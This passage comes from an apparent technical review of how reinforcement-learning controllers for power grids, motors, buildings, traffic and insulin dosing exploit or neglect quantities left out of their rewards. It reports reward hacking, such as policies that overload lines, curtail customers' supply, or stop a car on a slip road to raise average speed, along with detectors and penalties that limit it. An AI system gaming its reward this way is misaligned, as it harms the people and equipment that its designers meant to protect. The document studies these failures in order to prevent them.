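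The policies without a damping reward also finished with higher average damping than the baseline. They neglected damping but did not sacrifice it to avoid overloads, and the level they reached depended mostly on how the loads happened to move.

Both groups of policies changed the output of generators, but only those rewarded for damping adjusted the generators' voltage setpoints, which is also how grid operators prefer to increase damping. The reward formula explains the difference. Changing a setpoint by 0.01 per unit incurs a single penalty of 0.2 points. With the damping term, an extra percentage point of damping earns 0.2 points at every step, so a change that achieves this offsets its penalty immediately. Without the term, the same change only lowers the reward unless it also relieves an overload or the slack generator.

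Restoring damping would therefore have slightly reduced the first group's reward, so this is not quite a pure case of neglect. But the reduction would have come from changing the voltage, and the policies gained nothing from low damping itself.

This conclusion may not hold for other grids. On this grid, a policy could achieve good damping while keeping overloads close to zero, so it had little to gain by giving up damping. If relieving an overload required a poorly damped operating point, a policy trained with the same reward could exploit the reward's omission of damping.

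Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured the *critical clearing time*, which neither reward contained. This is how long a short circuit can last before the generators lose step with one another. In all 20 episodes they examined, the policy rewarded for damping left the grid with a longer critical clearing time than the passive baseline did. An unrewarded variable improved along with a rewarded one, although the comparison does not include the policies trained without the damping term.

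### Cheap generation and overloaded lines

The transmission task in *PowerZooJax* is a much clearer case of exploitation. The policy controls 54 generators on a test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines. Every half-hour it chooses which generators to run and how much each should produce. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which covers fuel, start-ups and keeping generators running. The benchmark separately records line overloads and shortfalls in reserve, which is the spare capacity of the running generators. The reserve target is 5% of demand.

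The table compares four methods on ordinary test days. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard training algorithm that the Danish team also used. PPO-Lagrangian adds learned multipliers for overloads and reserve shortfalls.

| Method | Operating cost per day | Half-hours with an overload | Half-hours short of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on cost alone | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
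| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

The rule in the second row starts the cheapest generators first until their capacity covers demand plus the reserve. It ignores line limits, so it gives a rough idea of how often lines overload when a controller doesn't consider those limits. The policy trained on cost overloaded lines almost three times as often as the rule did, so ignoring the limits cannot explain the whole result.

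The training curves also suggest exploitation, because overloads and reserve shortfalls both became more common as the policy's operating cost fell. The constrained policy removed the shortfalls and most of the overloads, but it cost £1.92 million a day more to run. That extra cost is also a sign of exploitation, because it means that restoring the ignored quantities lowered the reward.

The policy saves money by running fewer or cheaper generators. An overload saves no money by itself, but each generator left off removes some reserve and a possible way to route power around a congested line. This resembles the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which ignored attributes compete with rewarded ones for a single budget.

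The benchmark also measures how far flows exceed the limits. By this measure, the cost-only policy's average daily total was about 140 times the constrained policy's. On the cost-only policy's worst tenth of days, the total was more than ten times its own average. Its overload rate rose to 49% when the researchers lowered the line limits by 15%, and to 41% when they raised demand by 15%.

### Lower losses, better voltages and less electricity

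The distribution task in *PowerZooJax* was meant to show a similar conflict, in which reducing line losses pushes voltages towards the edges of their permitted band. The policy controls six flexible loads on a 33-node network. Every half-hour it can curtail some of their demand, so those customers never receive that energy, or postpone it by up to two hours. The reward counts only line losses, and a separate cost covers voltages outside 0.94 to 1.06 per unit.

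The results show the opposite. The last column counts the nodes outside the band at each half-hour step, averaged over the test days.

| Method | Voltage constraint in training | Losses per day | Nodes outside the band per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1.936 MWh | 0.0003 |
| Sauté PPO | Yes | 1.937 MWh | 0.0029 |
| Soft actor-critic | No | 2.318 MWh | 0.0548 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 2.411 MWh | 0.0173 |
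| Local voltage rule | Not trained | 2.859 MWh | 0.0704 |
| No control | Not trained | 2.891 MWh | 0.2067 |

Plain PPO had the lowest losses and the fewest violations. With no control there were about ten violations a day, counting each node in each half-hour separately. PPO-Lagrangian still had nearly one a day, while plain PPO had about one every two months. According to the benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian did poorly because violations soon became too rare to guide its multiplier, and training settled on a cautious policy.

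Voltage was therefore improved as a by-product in this task, not exploited or neglected, probably because of the actions available. Current flowing along a line both heats it and lowers the voltage at the far end. Where voltages are already low, reducing demand reduces the current, which both cuts losses and improves the voltage. The policies in this task could not control the voltage at the substation. A policy that could would also be able to cut losses by pushing the voltage towards the upper limit, because the same power needs less current at a higher voltage.

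A second task in the benchmark gives some support to this explanation. Twelve devices on a 141-node network (four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads) cooperate to reduce losses, and no voltage rises above that of the substation. Two of the three trained methods cut losses by 3.8% compared with no control. When the researchers tested those two methods' policies with a narrower voltage band of 0.96–1.04, without retraining, voltages left the band in 4.9 steps a day, compared with 8.7 with no control. Their reward included a voltage penalty, but the method with twice the penalty weight had the same losses and number of violations as the other, so the improvement probably came from reducing losses. The third method, which used a learned multiplier, barely reduced losses and still had violations in 7.9 steps a day.

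The 33-node task does show exploitation of curtailed demand, which appears in neither the reward nor the constraint. Plain PPO curtailed about 17 MWh of demand a day and saved less than 1 MWh of losses compared with no control, so customers went without roughly 18 MWh for each megawatt-hour saved. Sauté PPO, which tracks a budget for voltage violations, curtailed about as much. PPO-Lagrangian curtailed substantially less and had higher losses, while the local voltage rule curtailed less than 1 MWh a day.

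Curtailing demand is an easy way to reduce losses, because a line that carries less power wastes less. Only the caps on each load limit how much the policy can curtail, and restoring the customers' supply would lower the reward. In a real scheme the operator would probably pay customers for curtailment, and including that payment in the reward would train the policy to balance it against the saving. *PowerZooJax* lists the curtailed energy among its behaviour statistics and treats the resulting drop in peak demand as an achievement, though an operator whose main duty is to supply customers might not see it that way.

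### Uneven loading at the head of a feeder

Distribution networks usually deliver power over three *phases*, conductors whose alternating voltages are offset from one another by a third of a cycle. Houses, solar panels and car chargers often connect to only one phase, so one phase may carry much more power than the others. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) trained policies to correct this imbalance on a 123-node network by controlling power-electronic links that can move power between phases.

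According to Hussain and colleagues, rewarding a controller for keeping every voltage near 1.0 per unit and the three phases evenly spaced does not even out the loading at the feeder head, where the network connects to the wider grid. They therefore added a second objective that penalises the squared differences in power between the phases at that point. On eight test days, with a decision every three minutes, the resulting policy kept the differences within 0.1 per unit in 96% of cases.

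Hussain and colleagues' study doesn't establish whether this is neglect or exploitation, though it looks like neglect, since a link can improve voltages locally without evening out the power that enters the network. They give the claim as a reason for their design and do not test it by training the same policy without the second objective. Instead, they compare their policy with links operated only to keep voltages within limits, which shows that voltage control can leave the loading uneven. The comparison can't show whether a policy trained on voltage alone would leave the loading unchanged or make it worse. For instance, moving power between phases to correct a voltage at the far end of the feeder could increase the imbalance at its head.

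The same work describes how a quantity can be in the reward and still have little influence on the policy. The standard measure of voltage imbalance is usually much smaller than the ordinary deviations from nominal voltage, and Hussain and colleagues argue that adding the two together leads a policy to favour the larger term. They replaced the imbalance measure with errors in the phase angles and rescaled each part of the reward so that its maximum is 1. A check for unrewarded variables should therefore include quantities whose terms barely change the total reward, because they can be almost as unprotected as quantities with no term at all.

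### Battery charge that nobody manages

The most detailed recent figures on stored energy show neglect, even though it should be easy to exploit because a controller can spend it to improve almost anything else. These figures come from rule-based controllers, which do not learn. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified grid with 36 substations, 59 lines and a single 2,000 MWh store that starts a quarter full. At each five-minute step, a rule sets ten generators to match current demand as closely as possible, and the store absorbs or supplies the difference. A run ends early if the store reaches a limit, the network splits, or supply and demand no longer match.

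Engineers call such a rule *myopic* because it considers only the present step. Each generator has only five output levels, 20 MW apart, so the rule can rarely match demand exactly. The store takes up the difference and loses some energy whenever it charges or discharges. These small amounts add up, and nothing in the rule restores the charge.

| Controller | Mean survival, out of 3,000 steps |
|---|---|
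| Myopic rule with an uncorrected load forecast | 679 |
| Myopic rule with a corrected forecast | 1,627 |
| Myopic rule with the true load | 2,106 |
| True load and a rule for restoring the charge | 3,000 |

Even with perfect knowledge of the load, the myopic rule lasted only about seven days on average. Hu and colleagues then added a correction that steers the store back towards half full. It divides the missing energy by 12 hours and adds the result to the generators' target, up to 100 MW either way. A store that is a quarter full is 500 MWh short of half full, so the generators produce about 42 MW more than demand requires. With this correction, all five runs lasted the full ten days.

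The charge drifted for reasons unrelated to the controller's aim, and worse load information shortened the runs. In a related experiment with a larger store, a controller with imperfect load estimates sometimes outlasted one that knew the true load, because its earlier errors had by chance left more room in the store. Such chance variation is typical of neglect. Line overloads were also slightly rarer when the charge was restored, so the correction did not harm the lines.

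A learned policy might do better than the myopic rule or much worse. The reward that Hu and colleagues used for their five trained policies penalises any charge below 40% or above 60%. The penalty is 0.225 points per step when the store is a quarter full and 1.6 when it is empty, compared with the 1 point earned for each step survived. All 75 test runs of these policies lasted the full 3,000 steps, but we can't tell from them what the policies would have done without the penalty. Even without it, a policy would have a reason to keep the store away from its limits, because hitting one ends the run and loses the policy 50 points and all future reward.

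An older experiment, Fan and colleagues' PowerGym test, compared learned policies more directly. At normal load, leaving the batteries' final charge out of the reward did no visible harm. Under heavy load, the policy trained without that term used up charge to improve voltages, which is exploitation. Whether the omission did harm depended on whether using the stored energy could increase the reward.

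### Battery wear and trading profit

Wear is a less visible cost of using a battery, because it shows up only as a gradual loss of capacity. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* criticises common controllers for counting only the costs and profits of trading energy, even though replacing the battery is a substantial part of a microgrid's operating expenses. Its own reward adds a charge for wear at each step:

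wear charge = (health lost ÷ health lost by retirement) × replacement cost.

A battery's health is its current capacity as a share of its original capacity. If the owner retires the battery at 80% health, each percentage point lost costs a twentieth of the replacement price.

For example, suppose a 10 kWh battery costs €6,000 to replace and lasts 4,000 full cycles, so each cycle uses up €1.50 of its value. The household can sell surplus solar power for €0.10 per kWh and buys power in the evening for €0.22. Storing 10 kWh for the evening instead of selling it gains €1.20, ignoring losses. A reward that counts only trading therefore favours storing the energy every day, although each cycle leaves the owner €0.30 worse off. If the reward includes the wear charge, the best policy is to sell the surplus.

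In this example, the controller exploits the omission of wear, because the extra cycles earn reward and wear out the battery. The size of the effect depends on what the controller is allowed to do. In the microgrid study, the policy can only divide a surplus or shortage between the battery and the grid. It can't buy cheap power at night to use or sell later, which limits how heavily it can use the battery.

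On a representative day in the data-centre task of *PowerZooJax*, a policy trained with soft actor-critic charged the battery from the grid while power was cheap, discharged it through the morning price peak, recharged it at midday and cycled it again in the evening. *PowerZooJax* describes the reward as a combination of energy use, electricity cost and carbon emissions, and presents the repeated cycling as successful planning. That may be right if the price differences exceed the cost of battery wear. The published results don't show whether they do, because they report unfinished computing jobs, temperature and power balance but not wear.

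A comparison in Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), *Gym4ReaL*, another set of benchmark tasks, offers slightly more direct evidence. They used PPO to train a microgrid policy on a reward that includes battery wear, then tested it against four fixed rules over 28 episodes. The policy's results varied a great deal, but after accounting for wear it earned more than any of the rules, including one that favours using the battery, so always favouring the battery was not the best strategy there. But the policy and that rule also differ in other ways, so the difference in earnings can't be attributed to the wear term. Isolating the term's effect would require training the same policy with and without it and recording battery health both times.

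### How common the problem is

Among the recent studies discussed here, only Papadopoulos and colleagues and *PowerZooJax* trained a policy with a reward that omitted some quantity and then reported what happened to that quantity. Fan and colleagues did the same in 2021. All three studies used simulators. The policies neglected damping, exploited reserve, line loading and customers' demand, and improved distribution voltages. The effect on a battery depended on the load.

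These results cannot reliably show how often controllers exploit ignored quantities. Researchers tend to measure a quantity when they already suspect a conflict, which probably makes exploitation look more common than it is. *PowerZooJax*, for example, tracks overloads and reserve because grid engineers know that cutting operating costs can cause overloads and reduce reserve. Researchers also often add a quantity they worry about to the reward before training, as Hu and colleagues did with charge and Salaorni and colleagues did with wear. This is sensible engineering, but it biases the evidence in the other direction by removing the most likely cases of exploitation. Quantities that nobody thought to measure are missing altogether, so we cannot tell from published results how many of them a policy has damaged.

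It is unclear what to count as a single case, because a policy can improve one ignored quantity while worsening another. On the 33-node network, the policy that nearly eliminated voltage violations was also among those that cut off the most demand. Measuring only losses and voltages would have made this policy look harmless.

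## Evidence from motors, buildings, wind farms, traffic and insulin dosing

A grid policy may act once every few minutes, but a policy that drives a motor can send it hundreds of commands a second. Rapid changes in those commands heat and wear the motor, and a reward that measures only how closely the machine follows its target leaves out this heating and wear. As with grids, the policy is exploiting the omission, rather than just neglecting the motor's condition, if making the commands smoother lowers its reward.

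### Why a tracking reward favours extreme commands

Suppose a cart has to move 1 metre along a rail and stop, and its motor can accelerate or brake it at up to 1 m/s². Full power forward for one second and full power in reverse for the next gets it there in 2 seconds. At half power the trip takes 2.8 seconds. If the reward counts only the time spent away from the target, the best policy uses only the two extreme commands, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

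Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) worked out when a reward leads to bang-bang control in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* They consider a system whose state s changes as ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, where the command a lies between −1 and 1. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the best command at each moment maximises qa − c(a), where q is the future reward gained per unit of command and c(a) is the reward's penalty for using the motor.

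| What the reward subtracts | Best command | Best command if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 if q is positive, −1 if q is negative | 1 |
| The size of a | 0 if q is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power | 0 |
| The square of a | q/2, up to full power | 0.005 |

If the reward subtracts nothing for using power, even a tiny q leads to full power, which fits Russell's prediction that an optimiser would push ignored variables to extremes. If q keeps changing sign while the machine is near its target, the command switches back and forth between full power forward and full power in reverse.

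To test how far this applies to trained policies, Seyde and colleagues used four algorithms to train policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each command. On most of the simulated robot tasks, these policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which could also choose any value in between. The ordinary policies also chose extreme commands much of the time. The exception was a task that penalised effort, in which a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it. There the ordinary policy used extreme commands to swing the pole and commands near zero to balance it.

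In theory this is exploitation, because any gentler command earns less. In one experiment that supports this, penalising large commands and abrupt changes made a simulated four-legged robot move more smoothly but do worse on the original reward. Penalties on effort also hindered learning where rewards were rare, because ordinary policies learned to save effort and never found the reward.

### Switching that earns nothing

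Rapid switching can also result from a failure of training, in which case it lowers the reward. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task with almost no physics. The policy observes the error between a target and the current value, and its action is added directly to that value. The best action equals the error, but the trained policies acted almost like a two-position switch.

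For example, if the error is 0.5 and the policy can only add or subtract 1, the error alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 and never gets closer to zero. An action of 0.5 would remove the error in one step. Mysore and colleagues suggest that policies learn this oscillation early in training and then get stuck in it.

Their remedy, called CAPS, leaves the reward alone and penalises the policy's own outputs during training:

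J − λ_T · D(π(sₜ), π(sₜ₊₁)) − λ_S · D(π(sₜ), π(s̄ₜ)).

J is the usual training objective and D is the distance between two actions. The first penalty discourages different actions in successive states. The second discourages different actions in the current state and a slightly altered state s̄ₜ, so that sensor noise affects the commands less.

They tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone that had to follow a pilot's rotation commands. They compared it with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project whose designers had carefully tuned the reward to encourage smooth control. The smoothness score in the table weights each frequency in the motor commands by its amplitude, so a lower score means smoother commands. PID is a conventional controller that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

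| Controller in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 A | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 A | 4.30 |
| First CAPS penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 A | 1.10 |
| Second CAPS penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 A | 0.37 |
| Both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 A | 0.16 |

With both penalties, the current was 79% lower than Neuroflight's and the smoothness score was 96% lower. Tracking was noticeably worse, though Mysore and colleagues considered it acceptable for flight. The PID controller tracked slightly better than Neuroflight with about a third of the current, so accurate flight did not require Neuroflight's rapid switching.

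The drone test doesn't isolate the effect of CAPS, because the new policies also had a simpler reward, made up of tracking error and a minimum thrust. It does show that a policy can overheat the motors even when its reward includes smoothness. Neuroflight's commands already oscillated in simulation, with a score of 3.23, and oscillated more on the real drone.

When Mysore and colleagues instead filtered the commands after training in their simple tracking task, two filters caused overshoot and small oscillations, and a third led to a complete loss of control. The policy had learned how the system responds without a filter and overcorrected when the filter changed that response.

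### Velocities on a balancing cart

The reward in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) leaves out velocity. A motor moves a cart along a track to balance a pole, and the controller earns 1 point for each hundredth of a second that the cart is within 0.2 m of the centre and the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of upright. The cart can't travel fast in one direction for long without leaving that range, but it could shake back and forth at 0.5 m/s, reversing every tenth of a second, and still earn full reward because it would move over only 5 cm.

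Xu and Tran trained one policy on a detailed model of their laboratory cart-and-pole equipment and another on a simplified model without friction. Both policies had the same reward and balanced the pole in simulation. Xu and Tran tried each policy five times on the real cart. The policy from the simplified model failed in three trials. In the other two, it kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the motor constantly reversed and both cart and pole shook. The policy from the detailed model settled quickly and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14°.

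The reward permitted shaking in both cases, but only one policy produced it, so leaving velocity out of the reward can't be the whole explanation. Xu and Tran's sensitivity analysis suggests that the missing friction on the cart was a main cause. The shaking looks like neglect, since the policy gained nothing from it and it stopped with a better model. The laboratory plots show position and angle, so the evidence for the velocities is indirect.

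### Newer smoothing methods

Later researchers found that CAPS can smooth too much. In two tracking tests in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policies trained with CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, while those trained with a modified penalty scored −14.3 and −14.2. The modified penalty penalises changes in the rate at which the commands change, so it discourages zigzags but not a steady ramp. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) combines a similar term with one that keeps each action close to a prediction from the previous state.

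Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the first CAPS penalty and dropped the second. Their method, CATS, steadily raises the weight on the remaining penalty from zero over the course of training, so the policy learns the task before it has to act smoothly.

Ahn and colleagues argue that the first penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise, even without the second penalty. If two states can lead to the same next state, the first penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and therefore towards each other. They prove that the mean squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average penalty.

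They tested CATS with two training algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), on five simulated tasks. The table gives the results for robots with four, one and two legs. The smoothness score is calculated as in the drone study, but without the factor of 1,000.

| Task and algorithm | Return without CATS | Return with CATS | Score without CATS | Score with CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, PPO | 1,411 | 2,973 | 1.464 | 0.127 |
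| Four legs, SAC | 3,656 | 4,251 | 2.286 | 0.557 |
| One leg, PPO | 2,658 | 3,002 | 1.162 | 0.222 |
| One leg, SAC | 2,656 | 3,046 | 1.507 | 0.259 |
| Two legs, PPO | 3,510 | 4,071 | 1.682 | 0.407 |
| Two legs, SAC | 4,189 | 4,714 | 1.268 | 0.419 |

The score fell by an average of 63% across the ten combinations of task and algorithm, and the mean return did not fall in any of them. Much of the rapid switching in ordinary policies therefore earned no reward, so it counts as neglect. This is compatible with Seyde and colleagues' theory because the theory describes perfectly optimised policies, while real training stops short of the optimum. Smoothing can remove a lot of useless movement before it affects useful movement. Smoothing may also help the training itself. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) attributes some earlier successes to its indirect effect of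 making the estimate of future reward smoother.

Ahn and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly to preserve the return, so their results do not show that commands can always be made smoother without lowering it. When they applied the final penalty weight from the start of training to the four-legged robot with SAC, the commands became smoother still, with the score falling to 0.290, but the return dropped to 2,572. Beyond some point, smoother commands reduce the reward, and a policy that avoids them is exploiting a reward that leaves out wear.

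### Comfort and compressor starts in buildings

Heating and cooling systems have a similar problem with switching. Suppose a room warms by 2°C an hour with the compressor off and cools by 2°C an hour with it on. If the compressor switches whenever the room is 0.5°C from its target, it starts once an hour, and the temperature is off by 0.25°C on average. If it switches at 0.1°C, it starts five times an hour, and the average error falls to 0.05°C. The compressor runs half the time in both cases, so it uses the same energy, apart from start-up losses.

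A reward for comfort and energy favours faster compressor cycling if it penalises every deviation from the target temperature. The best policy then switches as often as the control interval allows, which exploits the compressor. If the reward instead treats all temperatures within half a degree of the target as equally comfortable, the extra starts do not increase the reward and would be neglect rather than exploitation.

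A penalty on starts gives the policy a reason to wait. Let B be the full width of the temperature swing in degrees, so B = 1 when the room drifts 0.5°C either way. The compressor then starts 1/B times an hour and the average error is B/4. If each degree of average error costs 1 point an hour and each start costs w points, the total cost is

B/4 + w/B,

which is lowest at B = 2√w. A penalty of 0.25 gives one start an hour, and a penalty of 0.01 gives five. Without a penalty, the best swing is zero.

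According to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), rapid switching in buildings brings minimal short-term gains and wears out valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. If so, a controller that switches rapidly because its reward omits wear gains very little by doing so. The paper's reward subtracts a measure of discomfort, the electrical power used and a penalty on changes in the commands. For a change of size Δ, the penalty is either Δ or log(1 + Δ).

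The linear penalty for fully opening a valve is 1, whether the controller does it in one step or ten equal steps. The logarithmic penalty totals 0.69 for one step and 0.95 for ten, so it favours a single large movement. The logarithmic form also keeps the large random changes at the start of training from dominating the reward.

### Power and structural loads in wind farms

The air behind a wind turbine is slower and more turbulent, so turbines further back produce less. A wind-farm controller can turn the front turbine slightly out of the wind. This lowers the front turbine's output but steers the slow air away from the turbine behind it. Suppose the front turbine falls from 1 MW to 0.9 MW and the rear one rises from 0.5 MW to 0.7 MW. The farm gains 0.1 MW, so the turn increases a reward based only on power.

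The reward doesn't include the loads on the blades and towers. A turbine at an angle to the wind loads its blades unevenly. If the slow air behind it covers half of the rear turbine's rotor, each blade passes in and out of that air on every turn, and the repeated change in load causes fatigue. But if the slow air misses the rear turbine completely, that turbine's loads may fall. Rewarding power could therefore damage the turbines or protect them, depending on the wind direction and the spacing between them. Testing this would require comparing turbine loads under a policy trained on power alone with the loads when every turbine faces the wind.

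### Nine proxy rewards

The most systematic evidence on omitted quantities comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained policies on proxy rewards and then scored them on the true ones. They used simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, as well as the video game Riverraid. Their proxies go wrong in three ways:

- A *misweighted* proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions.
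- An *ontological* error uses a different quantity to express the same goal, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- An error of *scope* measures the right quantity in only part of the system.

For each proxy, the largest neural network trained had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Type of error | Proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden drop |
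|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighted | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighted | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighted | Too small a penalty on illness | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
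| Riverraid | Misweighted | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that replaced or left out something. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that even a badly weighted term can give some protection.

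The clearest case of exploitation is a motorway junction where the policy controls some of the cars and human drivers control the rest. Small networks learned to merge from the slip road, which briefly slowed traffic on the main road. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which earned more because the reward was average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the main road and one on the slip road would all travel at 20 m/s after a merge. If the car on the slip road stops instead, the other 20 can travel at 25 m/s, and the average speed rises to 23.8 m/s. Over 1 km, those 20 cars each take 40 seconds instead of 50. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before driving on, the average travel time for all 21 rises to about 69 seconds.

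Pan and colleagues call such a change in behaviour a *phase transition*. As the networks grew, the true reward dropped suddenly when the policy adopted a new strategy. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally.

The researchers also measured capability in ways other than network size. When they let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly. With the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

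In the COVID task, the policy could tighten or loosen restrictions each day. Larger networks tightened them earlier, which kept hospital cases and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political backlash from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. Whether the policy is worse depends on how much weight one gives to that backlash.

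The glucose result depends even more on the choice of true reward. The policy decided every five minutes how much insulin to give, and its proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Treatment by the larger networks cost more overall, so they must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented. Many patients and doctors would still prefer the safer treatment.

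The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of these tasks, including some where the true reward fell, so a designer who checked the correlation on ordinary behaviour could easily have approved the proxy.

As a safeguard, Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a *trusted policy*, one that people had already judged acceptable. None of the detectors worked on every task. The one that did best on the COVID policies gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 88% of the time. On the traffic policies whose proxy reward covered only the merge, it did so 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

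### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted policy during training instead of checking for problems afterwards. Their method penalises the new policy for moving away from the trusted one, which is the base policy in their definition of reward hacking. They reason that a designer picks a proxy because it works for familiar behaviour. For example, higher average speed usually means shorter travel times in ordinary traffic, where drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a slip road.

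The penalty compares how often the two policies take each action in each state (their occupancy measures μ). Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the trusted policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement over the trusted policy:

ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

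where χ² is the average of μ_new/μ_trusted − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. For instance, take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

Training therefore maximises J_proxy − λ√χ². The theorem suggests λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²), so the penalty should be larger when the correlation r is weaker. The occupancy measures of neural-network policies are too complicated to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate χ².

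A simpler method compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same state, but small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, but its patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure counts that drift directly.

The experiments reused three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The glucose experiment reversed the roles of the rewards, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized saving on insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Both penalties use χ².

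| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the policies did far worse than the trusted policies on every task, which is strong evidence of exploitation. The penalty on states and actions prevented this. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, and the best variant Laidlaw and colleagues tried reached 21%.

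These figures are somewhat optimistic because each method used the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well might train on it directly. The method worked over a fairly wide range of weights, though, so the weight may not have to be exact.

The guarantee is less useful when the trusted policy rarely gives the right dose. If, in a single state, that policy gives the dose a patient needs with probability p and a new policy always gives it, then χ² = 1/p − 1. When p is one half, χ² is 1, and with r = 0.8 the proxy gain has to exceed 0.6 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement. When p is 1%, χ² is 99, and the gain has to exceed about 6 standard deviations. If the trusted policy never gives the right dose, χ² is infinite, and the penalty rules out that dose just as it would rule out a dangerous dose the policy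 never gives.

A trusted policy that behaves well but shows little variety creates a different problem. Suppose a grid's existing controller always keeps the battery full. Because the charge never changes, a proxy that places no value on charge may still match the true reward perfectly in the operator's records. The estimated correlation is then 1, so the formula for λ gives a penalty of zero. The theorem still applies to policies that visit only states the old controller visited, but nothing in the training objective would keep a new policy from draining the battery.

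## Does a penalty remove the damage or move it?

A designer who finds that a policy overloads a line can add a penalty for overloads and train it again. If the overloads stop, the new policy may have sent the power over an idle line without making anything else worse. It may have started a more expensive generator, in which case the designer will see the extra cost in the reward. Or it may have relieved the line by draining a battery whose charge nobody records, and the designer will probably conclude that the penalty had no side effects.

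To tell whether a penalty removes damage or moves it, researchers need to compare two policies that differ only in the penalty, and to measure quantities outside the reward. When Ahn and colleagues penalised abrupt commands, the robots moved more smoothly and their returns did not fall. When Fan and colleagues penalised a low final charge under heavy load, the batteries ended with more charge but voltage violations grew. The designers could see this because the reward also counted voltage. In both comparisons, damage to anything the researchers did not measure would have gone unnoticed.

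### Power balance and too few devices

The power entering a network has to equal demand plus losses at every moment. If a penalty makes a policy take 1 MW less from a battery, that megawatt has to come from another source, from lower losses or from cutting supply to customers. Losses are usually a small share of the total, so other equipment or customers have to make up most of the difference. In the two-source example, the penalty on battery use shifted the burden to both the other source and customers.

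Damage also moves when a controller has fewer devices than quantities to protect. Suppose a single voltage regulator serves a long line and raises or lowers the voltage equally everywhere. A node near the regulator is at 1.045 per unit and a node at the far end is at 0.940. The permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 is 0.100 wide, but the two voltages are 0.105 apart, so every setting leaves at least one node outside the band, and the shape of the penalty determines which customers that affects.

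| Penalty for each node outside the band | Best change in voltage | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Any that leaves only one node outside | One node takes all of it |
| Linear | Anywhere from +0.005 to +0.010 | 0.005 in total, split in any proportion |
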